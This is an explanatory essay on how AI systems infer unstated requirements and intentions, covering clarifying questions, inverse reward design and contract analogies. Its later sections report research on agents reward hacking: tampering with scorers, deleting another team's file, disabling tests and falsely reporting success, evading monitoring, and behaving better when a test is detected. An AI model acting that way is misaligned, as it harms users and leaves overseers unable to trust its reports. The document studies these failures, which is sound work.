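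Some requirements conflicted, such as making a product description easy to skim and following other formatting rules. Others were met less often even without an obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to follow an instruction to use analogies and examples. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a limited ability to follow many instructions at once, so each sentence a developer adds to secure one requirement may make the model less likely to meet another.

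They propose stating only the requirements that a model would otherwise miss. With 19 candidates there are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible prompts, too many to try. One of their two methods includes or omits each requirement, uses the results so far to choose which combination to test next, and tests at most nine prompts. The other has a language model rewrite the whole prompt, guided by a separate score for each requirement. Both started from prompts with 19 requirements for Llama 3.3. The table shows the average share of requirements met.

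| Task | Original prompt | Rewritten with separate scores | Selected requirements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining code | 75.4% | 84.2% | 77.3% |
| Advising travellers | 80.3% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Describing products | 83.5% | 91.3% | 92.2% |

Selecting requirements also shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The improvement for travel advice is too small to mean much, and current models may gain less because they follow instructions better than Llama 3.3. Both methods also need an automatic test for each requirement, so somebody must think of the requirement first. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend searching for requirements systematically, for example by studying a model's mistakes, and testing all of them after every update, including those the prompt omits.

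For ordinary users, the problem is usually that they say too little. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) collects 653 questions that people posted with pictures on Korean websites. One person wrote, "How do I remove this?" and explained only that a part had remained after the hook came off. GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to include the missing information, and three annotators checked the results. In the rewritten version, this person asks how to remove the metal fitting left in the ceiling after detaching a white hook hanger.

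Rewriting the questions raised all six models' scores by 8 to 22 points. GPT-5 went from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano from 21.2% to 43.0%. Letting GPT-5 search the web while answering the original questions helped less, raising its score to about 55.6%. A search works poorly if the model doesn't know what "this" refers to.

Only part of the improvement comes from supplying what users had left out. GPT-5.1 could see the pictures and use web search, and the rewritten questions describe what the pictures show. One of them names the video game in a screenshot, so the model doesn't have to recognize it. Many users could not have written these versions themselves. For example, one user posted a picture of a part in her ceiling because she didn't know what it was called and couldn't look it up by name.

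### When a question is worth asking

Let *p* be the probability that the model's best guess is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of asking. If the answer would settle the matter, the model should ask when

$$(1 - p)\,L > c.$$

Suppose a woman tells an assistant to organize a family dinner "on Friday". The assistant is 95% sure that she means this Friday and not the next, and answering a question would take her 2 minutes. If it is only planning the shopping, a mistake might waste 20 minutes of her time. The expected loss is 0.05 × 20 = 1 minute, so it should guess. If it is about to send invitations to 30 relatives, a mistake might waste 200 minutes. The expected loss is 10 minutes, so it should ask. With a 5% chance of error and a 2-minute question, asking becomes worthwhile once a mistake would waste more than 40 minutes.

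A fixed rule such as "ask if you are less than 90% sure" would treat the two cases alike. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compared such thresholds with a method that weighs the expected benefit of a question against the effort of answering it. They tested both on the game of 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Their method did at least as well as the best threshold in every case and needed no tuning.

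*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the general idea to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. The value of a piece of information is the expected result of the best action after learning it, minus the expected result of the best action now. A question can therefore remove a lot of uncertainty and still have no value. If the woman would be equally happy with any of five tablecloths, asking which one she prefers won't improve the dinner.

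The simple rule also ignores the chance that the user will notice a mistake and correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) takes this into account. Its method completed more tasks with fewer questions than several alternatives, including one that picks whichever question reduces uncertainty most. In the notation above, if the user catches a mistake in time with probability *q*, and fixing it then costs *r*, the model should ask when

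$$(1 - p)\,\big[(1 - q)\,L + q\,r\big] > c.$$

If the assistant shows the woman the invitation before sending it, she may have a 90% chance of spotting the wrong date, and correcting it might take 10 minutes. The expected loss falls from 10 minutes to 0.05 × (0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 10) = 1.45 minutes, so the assistant can go ahead without asking. An image model likewise seldom needs to ask about forks, because the requester sees the picture within seconds and can request another.

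### Ten samples that agree

The rule depends on how accurately *p* is estimated. In programming, a popular method is to have a model write several programs for the same task and run them on the same inputs. If the programs behave differently, the task is treated as ambiguous and the model asks a question. Otherwise, it goes ahead without asking.

Richter and Papadakis (2026) show in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that agreement among a model's programs is weak evidence that the task is clear. One task in the MBPP benchmark is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The description could mean the largest number of any kind or the largest whole number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the former, but the benchmark's tests require the latter.

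Richter and Papadakis measured how common this is using versions of 378 MBPP tasks that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They generated ten programs per task with each of three models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. All ten programs behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw. With 25 programs per task, the range was 23.8% to 61.6%.

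The models often agreed on the wrong behaviour, settling on a single wrong program for 23% to 55% of the altered tasks, compared with 10% to 16% of the originals. "Wrong" here means that the program failed the original task's tests, whose requirements nobody could reliably infer from a description that contradicts them. The figures therefore exaggerate how badly the models guessed, but they still show that disagreement between programs failed to signal the problem in these cases. Alterations made almost no difference on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, where the models already agreed on wrong programs for 18% to 32% of the original tasks, probably because the problems were too difficult.

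Richter and Papadakis also simulated the whole method with GPT-4.1-mini and a second model that played the user and was told what the program should do. Asking questions raised the share of correct programs for ambiguous MBPP tasks from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below the 75.8% for the original descriptions. Across five sets of altered tasks, the method produced a wrong program without asking any questions in 11% to 49.7% of cases.

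Agreement between samples shows how consistently the model writes a program, not the chance *p* that this user wants it. Suppose half of all users want the largest whole number and half want the largest number of any kind. A model that writes the program for any kind of number 99% of the time will produce ten matching samples in about 90% of trials, though its guess is right for only half of users. Preference training may contribute, since it can turn a mild tendency into a near-certainty, but Richter and Papadakis did not test this.

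Drawing more samples is expensive. If ten sampled programs all match, we can be 95% confident only that the model would write something different less than about 26% of the time. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 matching programs per task, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for the 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even then, the agreement would only show what the model tends to write, which may not be what the user wants.

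Comparing programs from different models may reveal ambiguity better than comparing programs from one model. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) cites a set of ambiguous tasks called Orchid, on which two programs gave different results for 28% of inputs when the same model wrote both, and for 57% when different models wrote them. Changing the form of the answer can help too. In one case in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), a model translated a task into two formal languages. Its translations mostly agreed within each language, but differed between the two languages in how they treated an empty word. Models that learned from similar text can still miss the same ambiguity, so agreement between them doesn't prove that a task is clear.

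### Whether models ask

Older models often failed to notice that a request lacked necessary information. In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) removed key facts from requests, for example cutting "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" to "What is the weather?" They then asked each model whether it had enough information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed the gap in 42% of cases and GPT-4o in 18%. But GPT-4o completed slightly more tasks (36% against 31%), so noticing a gap and handling it well are partly separate skills. Letting the models consult a person improved their results.

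Newer models still tend to act too soon. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and Andre, 2026) tested assistants for drivers that had 58 tools for tasks such as navigation and charging. Some requests were ambiguous, and the assistant had to ask the driver or look up the answer. Even leading reasoning models passed fewer than half of these tasks, mainly because they acted before they had the information they needed.

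One cause may be how developers collect preferences. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues point out in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* that raters often judge a single reply. A rater comparing an answer with a clarifying question is likely to prefer the answer, because he never sees the better answer the question would have led to. A model trained on such ratings learns to answer at once, or to hedge with a long reply that covers every possibility. Herlihy and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 real queries, and it labelled more than 23% as lacking information needed for a good answer. GPT-4 usually answered such queries directly.

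Training can change this. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a reward for questions that recover missing information. An agent trained with another method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked a question for 85.6% of vague instructions. An agent that always asked would score 100% on that measure, so, as with selectivity, the response to clear instructions matters too. The CLEAT agent's decision whether to ask was correct for 83.95% of vague and clear instructions combined. Agents using some other methods in the comparison asked questions at a similar rate but were much less accurate about when to ask.

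The agent also has to ask the right question. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a user wanted a program to "organize" some items. GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting the list. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items and how to handle their ID, and took three turns to reach the sorting order. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) makes it easier to measure whether an agent asks the right question. Each of its 419 programming tasks is missing one to three pieces of information, and each missing piece is paired with the question that would supply it.

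An agent can also state its assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to vague queries into categories, including stating an assumption, asking, and not noticing the problem. A sentence such as "I have assumed that you mean this Friday" takes a few seconds to read. It makes the user more likely to catch a mistake, which raises *q* in the formula above, but it doesn't help if the agent has already sent the invitations.

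Early assumptions cause problems in long conversations because later work builds on them. They caused part of the 25-point drop in scores reported in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. Suppose a wrong assumption would mean redoing every later step of a task, at 10 minutes a step. If the assumption is 95% likely to be right and asking takes 2 minutes, asking saves time on average once more than four steps depend on the answer. Waiting can still be sensible if the agent is likely to come across the answer in the meantime, because that would spare the user an unnecessary interruption.

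### Checking

An agent doesn't need to ask the user when it can look up the answer itself. The same rule applies, with *c* as the time it takes to look. This is often a fraction of a second, so an agent should check far more often than it asks.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents do this. Its 205 scenarios take place on a simulated iPhone, where the agent can inspect and change settings but can't ask the user anything. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. Besides connecting the AirPods, the agent should switch the sound to mono so that neither listener misses half of it, and correct the balance, which is set heavily to one side. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent then has to press play again. Other scenarios involve deleting old documents that may have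 no backup, or forwarding emails to a supplier when the thread contains internal comments about prices.

An agent passed a scenario only if it met every requirement on a list, typically three to five items long. GPT-5.2-pro did best of the 16 models.

| Model | Scenarios passed | Average share of requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 68.0% |
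| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5% | 53.2% |

The two columns differ because an agent can meet most requirements and still fail most scenarios, which is the same problem as with the ten defaults. Newer models weren't always better, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both did worse than GPT-5. Extra reasoning time raised the pass rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by about 1.5 points but didn't help the other models tested.

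Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which an agent met only some of the requirements but could have discovered the rest. Some agents acted without looking at the calendar or the current settings. Others turned on a feature but not the settings it depended on, or changed something without considering whether the change should be temporary. Acting without looking is the clearest failure to check, because a single look would have revealed the requirement.

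The 48.3% doesn't estimate how often agents fail in everyday use, because a program kept revising draft scenarios until a strong model failed, and a scenario went into the final set only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. This selection also makes the ranking less reliable, since each scenario counts against the models whose failures got it included. The scenarios have no counterparts with the hidden requirement removed, so the test wouldn't catch an agent that switched every pair of headphones to mono. That agent would pass that part of the AirPods scenario but annoy anyone listening to music alone.

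Newer agents do better on at least some tests of how they reach a goal. *BizAgentBench* (2026) requires an agent to achieve a business task's goal, follow the proper process and leave protected things alone. Claude Opus 5 met all these requirements in 64.0% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%, though GPT-6 Sol's rate fell to 40.0% when it had to succeed on all three attempts at a task. The tasks differ from those given to earlier agents, so the scores don't show how much agents have improved at meeting unstated requirements since early 2026.

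### Was it fair to expect?

A test of unstated requirements can be unfair if a requirement is just the author's quirk. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two experts review each scenario and kept it only if everyone agreed that the requirement was a shared expectation, but this is hard to do for thousands of programs.

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the behaviour of models instead. Its system audits programs that have already passed a benchmark's official tests. An AI agent looks for a requirement that the program may violate and writes a new test for it. The new test counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and the audited program fails. A second agent then confirms that the task requires the behaviour being tested. Of 4,487 passing programs, 34.4% failed at least one such test. One task asked for a music server to store the location of album artwork in its database.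 GPT-5.6 Sol's program passed although it never created the database column, because the official test only checked that the program could find an image file.

The artwork requirement was explicit, so the failure was clearly the program's. For an unstated requirement, Yao and colleagues look at what the other models did. They count a model as skipping the requirement if most of its passing programs for that task fail the new test. Let ρ be the share of models that skip it. If ρ is at most one half, at least half the models met the requirement without an instruction, so it was fair to expect. If ρ is above one half, they attribute the failure to the task description and don't count it against the program. With six models, the requirement is fair to expect if two skip it (ρ = 1/3) but not if four do (ρ = 2/3). They count models instead of programs so that a model with many runs doesn't dominate.

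By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark had at least one unfair requirement. One task involves a window that displays a growing log, and asks for a flag to record whether the view is "following the end". The description doesn't specify the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution sets it to false in that case, but all 30 programs set it to true whenever the view was at the bottom. Both choices are sensible, so it would be wrong to penalize any of the 30.

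But most models may skip a requirement even when it is clear. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this may happen because training rewarded the models only for passing tests, or because the models all misread the task in the same way, as Richter and Papadakis found. In Opper's test of the car wash question, 62% of the models never gave the right answer. Under the rule, it would therefore have been unfair to expect a model to know that the car has to be at the car wash, although most people chose to drive. That verdict could also change with the next generation of models, even if the question stayed the same.

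A model majority is therefore useful for finding doubtful requirements with little effort, but people should make the final decision. An auditor could show only the task description to several programmers who haven't seen the reference solution and ask what they would expect. If they disagree, the author can add what is missing. For the log window, that is one sentence defining the flag and an example with automatic scrolling turned off.

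## From inferring an intention to acting on it

Some of the programs that Yao and colleagues audited passed every official test without doing what the task required, because the tests checked only part of what it required. A reward function, the formula that scores what a system does, can have the same gap, and training adjusts the system to raise that score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, recall a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a program for points. The program learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

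Prompts, reward functions and tests are all specifications, meaning explicit statements of what a system should do. They name a goal but usually omit most of what the system should leave undamaged while pursuing it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that reward functions are difficult to design because the designer has to specify both what to do and what not to do.

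A waiter uses what he knows about restaurants to fill the gaps in an order. The boat-racing program had no such knowledge of races, but having it would not have raised its score. A system therefore needs both to work out what the requester wants, which is called intent inference, and to act on it when the stated goal rewards something else.

### A wish granted literally

The best-known story about this problem is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which imagines a device called the Outcome Pump that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building where his mother is trapped. The device doesn't understand English, so he identifies her with a photograph and sets the device to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

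He could have ruled out explosions, but then she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. The device has a regret button and avoids futures in which the user presses it, but in the story a burning beam kills him before he can press it.

The wish sounds safe to the person making it because a human rescuer would never consider these plans. As with Searle's steak, the list of exceptions keeps growing, but here the device searches all possible futures for one that fits the words. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

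How badly the wish goes wrong depends on how hard the device pushes. If an outcome *o* would normally have probability *P*(*o*), and the device resets time with probability *R*(*o*) when it happens, the new probability is

$$P_{\text{new}}(o) \propto P(o)\,\big(1 - R(o)\big).$$

Suppose a firefighter has a 1 in 10 chance of carrying the mother out, and an explosion has a 1 in a million chance of throwing her clear. The explosion becomes the more likely outcome only if it is more than 100,000 times as likely as the rescue to avoid a reset. If the device favoured distance only mildly, the user would almost certainly get the firefighter, so the story works only if the device favours extra distance very steeply.

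The same is true of generative models. They learn from human examples, which seldom include rescues with explosives, so ordinary sampling will rarely produce such a plan. Training a model hard to raise a score can change that, as in the calculation where strong preference training left almost nothing but forks.

### The stated reward as evidence

One remedy is to stop treating the reward function as the goal. In inverse reward design, a method from Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, the robot treats the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the situations she had in mind:

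$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r^*(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde r, \tilde M)\big]\Big).$$

Here *r̃* is the stated reward, *r*\* is the intended one, and *M̃* is the setting the designer was thinking of. The expectation is how good the robot's behaviour *ξ* would be by the intended standard if it followed the stated reward in that setting. The number β measures how skilled the designer is. The robot then works backwards:

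$$P(r^* \mid \tilde r, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M)\, P(r^*).$$

This has the same form as the Rational Speech Act model, with the designer as the speaker and the reward function as her sentence.

A small grid shows how it works. Suppose the designer tests her robot on a map with two routes to the target, one over three squares of grass and the other over five squares of dirt. Each dirt square costs 1 point. The robot starts out thinking that grass is equally likely to cost 1 point or 4. The designer can write a reward that sends the robot over the grass or one that sends it round by the dirt, and she writes the second. With β at 1, the chance of that choice is

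$$\frac{e^{-5}}{e^{-5} + e^{-3}} \approx 0.12$$

if grass really costs 1, and above 0.99 if it costs 4. The robot's probability that grass is costly therefore rises from 50% to about 89%.

The test map has no lava, and the designer didn't think of it. The stated reward happens to give lava the same penalty as dirt, 1 point a square. Suppose the robot starts with a 1% probability that the penalty the designer would want for lava is 100. Both possibilities predict the same behaviour on the test map, so the probability stays at 1%. The designer had no reason to mention lava, so her silence is not evidence that it is safe.

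The robot then faces a new map, where it can cross three squares of lava or detour over seven squares of dirt. A robot that follows the stated reward compares 3 points with 7 and crosses the lava. A robot that averages over its uncertainty does the same, since the expected penalty for the lava is 3 × (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100), or about 6, which is still less than 7. Only a robot that plans for the worst case compares 300 with 7 and takes the detour. The method therefore combines an inference about what the designer meant with a cautious rule for acting on it, and in this example the inference alone would not have kept the robot off the lava.

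Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the combination on simulated maps, which had no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. The cautious robots entered the lava less often than the literal ones, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, and the cautious ones because the sorting made the intended reward harder to infer.

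The method requires the setting the designer had in mind and a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. It also assumes that her reward works well in that setting and that any mistakes she makes are random. Someone who types a prompt into a chatbot supplies no test map, so a model has to infer which situations she was thinking of. Worst-case planning also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. They expected that it would be better to use the uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions.

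### The vase that nobody broke

A robot can also infer what a person wants from the state of the room. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine a woman called Alice who tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. Alice has been walking about the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she hadn't cared about it, she would probably have broken it by now.

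To use this evidence, the robot considers every past that could have led to the present state *s*₀, and adds up how likely each one would be if Alice had preferences θ:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts}} p(\text{past}, s_0 \mid \theta).$$

The robot then looks for the preferences that make the present state most likely. Suppose Alice would have a 50% chance of breaking the vase on each trip across the room if she were indifferent to it, and would never break it if she cared. After five trips, the chance that an indifferent Alice would have left it intact is 1 in 32. If the robot initially considered both possibilities equally likely, finding the vase intact lowers its probability that she is indifferent to about 3%. The carpet provides no such evidence, because it looks the same whether or not she likes walking on it.

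Shah and colleagues compared this method with three others in simulated rooms. One followed the instruction literally, another penalized any change to the room, and the third penalized actions that made some states of the room unreachable.

| Task | Literal | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
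| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, unasked | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Pick apples, unasked | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot penalized for change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. Neither penalty let the robot use up a battery, though Alice wanted the train to keep running. Inferring what Alice cared about from the state of the room failed with the distant vase, because the vase would have survived whether she cared about it or not. The inference worked even for that vase when the robot wasn't told where Alice had started and had to consider every possible starting point.

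These results depend on strong assumptions. The robot must know how the room works, so that it can distinguish what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. In these tests it was also given a hand-written list of features that might matter and a figure for how long Alice had been acting. If that figure is too low, the intact vase is only weak evidence that Alice meant to avoid it. If it is too high, the robot still avoids the vase but may stop picking apples, because collecting only two in that time suggests she didn't want them much. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced some of the hand-written parts with learned ones, and its program could reproduce a simulated movement skill from a single snapshot of it.

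The method also misses anything people value but did nothing to preserve. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there in spite of human activity. The opposite mistake also seems possible. If a window has been broken for months because nobody could afford to fix it, the robot might infer that its owners like it that way.

The robot was right that Alice wanted apples, but Shah and colleagues doubt that it should start on a task it has inferred when she has given it a different one. The inferred preferences usually favour leaving the room as it is, while an instruction usually requires some change, so the two will often conflict. In the experiments, the robot maximized a weighted sum of the two, with a weight the researchers had tuned. They suggest that it might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what to do.

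### Contracts with missing terms

Lawyers and economists have dealt with incomplete specifications for much longer. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete, but neither side intends it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify every fact. Sometimes the two sides leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a court decide later, when more is known. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that most of these reasons have counterparts in reward functions, and conclude that a wrongly specified reward is the normal case rather than an accident.

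Incomplete contracts still work because law and custom supply the missing terms. A buyer who receives rotten peas, for example, can rely on a standard the contract never mentions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI systems that can fill gaps from the same sources.

The comparison is weaker for motives. The farmer has his own interests and needs a reason to serve the buyer's, while an AI system gets its goal from its designer, so its goal should not conflict with the designer's. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that it does conflict whenever the stated reward differs from what the designer wants, because the system pursues the stated reward.

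Enforcement also differs. The farmer can guess what a court would decide, and he would lose money or customers if he ignored it. The boat-racing program could not guess a court's decision and had no money or customers to lose. A modern language model was trained on a great deal of text about contracts and spoiled food, and can probably predict what a court would decide about the peas, but no court can fine it. Its developer can retrain it, but only with another reward or test, which may have gaps of its own.

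### Rules that developers write

Developers also set out in general terms how their models should treat what a request omits. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says the model should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. It should also respect background standards that a user might not mention even if asked about her goals, such as staying in the programming language she is already using. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but need not fix them.

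The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter, and to consider the likely unstated goals of the people involved. They also explicitly limit how models may act on those goals. For example, a model may advise a user who is having trouble with a peer, but it must not contact the peer on its own initiative.

Both documents allow implied intent to shape how a model carries out a task but caution against using it to create new tasks. By either standard, a robot in Alice's house should avoid the vase without being told and should probably ask before picking the apples. Like the general clauses about the steak, these rules depend on the reader's judgement in each case. They describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models may behave differently.

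### Understanding and wanting

GPT-4, released in 2023, seemed to follow ordinary instructions sensibly. It would not have suggested blowing up a building to get someone out of it, so people disputed whether Yudkowsky's story still described a real difficulty.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that GPT-4's abilities should change some minds at MIRI. He says people once thought it very hard to write down a function that ranks outcomes roughly as a person would, and that GPT-4 comes close to being such a function. He explicitly doesn't claim that MIRI expected AI systems to be unable to understand human values, and he accepts that a system could have access to such a function without caring about it.

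In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* complaining that people were misrepresenting it. He writes that the essay is about how complex human values are, and therefore how much a developer would have to get a superintelligence to want, not about what a superintelligence could predict or understand. He adds that the device in the story isn't an AI.

Other critics of Barnett's argument add that developers can't connect a system directly to human values and have to use something physical, such as a person pressing a button. A sufficiently capable system might then get more reward by drugging the person or taking over the button. These critics also doubt that a rough judge of outcomes would be good enough if a powerful system were searching for plans the judge would approve. The picture checkers are a modest example of this weakness, since even a good one missed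 a fifth of the errors people had marked.

Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree less than it first appears. In the notation of inverse reward design, Barnett argues that a good estimate of *r*\* is now available, and Yudkowsky replies that a system might still pursue *r̃*. Barnett's point does remove one obstacle. People can now tell a machine to get the mother out safely and rely on it to know what "safely" includes, which nobody could do in 2007. Whether the machine would act on that knowledge is a separate question, which researchers can partly test.

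### Agents that cheat

The relevant tests give an agent a task with a clear purpose and a shortcut that defeats that purpose. Researchers call taking the shortcut "reward hacking". The largest recent comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

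The cheating described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
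| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The exact order of the leading models is uncertain because the margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%), but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

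Differences in understanding don't easily explain it either. All of these models are recent and capable, and Gemini 3.8 Flash could probably explain why an agent shouldn't tamper with a scorer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute also suggest that understanding isn't the main difference. The models tested had to find a hidden piece of text in hacking exercises while staying within set limits. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 broke the limits in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. CyberScoop reports that cheating was unrelated to a model's capability, and that the researchers suspect training methods.

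*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) provides more direct evidence from 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. Another deleted a test it had failed to convert and announced that the tests had been converted. The agents that disabled tests, at least, had evidently understood what the user wanted.

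These cases support Yudkowsky's distinction because the systems can state an intention and still act against it. They don't refute Barnett, who had already accepted the distinction. They also don't test his claim that a model's judgement could serve as the specification, since an agent that exploits a flawed scorer shows only that the scorer was flawed. The low rates show that developers can make models respect clear intentions in most test runs, which the story of the Outcome Pump gives little reason to expect. None of this evidence involves a superintelligence, which was Yudkowsky's main concern.

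### What the rates leave open

A cheating rate counts actions, and the same action can have several causes. The agent that deleted the other team's file may have seen that the file was in use and deleted it anyway, or it may never have looked, like the agents in *Implicit Intelligence* that changed settings without checking them. The damage is the same either way, but a developer needs to know which happened, because an agent that never looked mainly needs to check more.

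An agent may also misjudge what the rules allow. When users challenged the models in the UK tests, fewer than half said that breaking the rules had been wrong. The rest may have read the limits as flexible, or they may have been defending what they had already done. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded the task's scope and used some form of deception. Concealment is better evidence that an agent had registered the rule, though a list of known incidents can't show how often agents conceal what they do.

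A low rate is ambiguous too. In November 2026, the LessWrong user peralice reported a small experiment on a task that tempts agents to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). When one sentence was added to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

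The most obvious explanation is that Fable 5.2 behaves better when it detects a test. If so, its 4.1% on Gray Swan's tracker may understate how often it cheats in ordinary work. But the extra sentence also makes the purpose of the task clearer, so an agent that had thought the shortcut was legitimate might drop it on learning that its behaviour was what mattered. The experiment used only one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

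More controlled changes to the prompt could separate some of these causes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into command-line tasks and varies how much the prompt reveals about them. If an agent stops cheating when the prompt states the rule plainly, it had probably failed to infer the rule. If it keeps cheating, a failure of inference is a much less likely explanation. If it avoids only the shortcuts the prompt names, the developer is back to listing exceptions, like the man with the Outcome Pump.

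As with the car wash questions, researchers would also need versions of the tasks where the shortcut is allowed, for example because the other team has said it no longer needs its 9,100-megabyte file.
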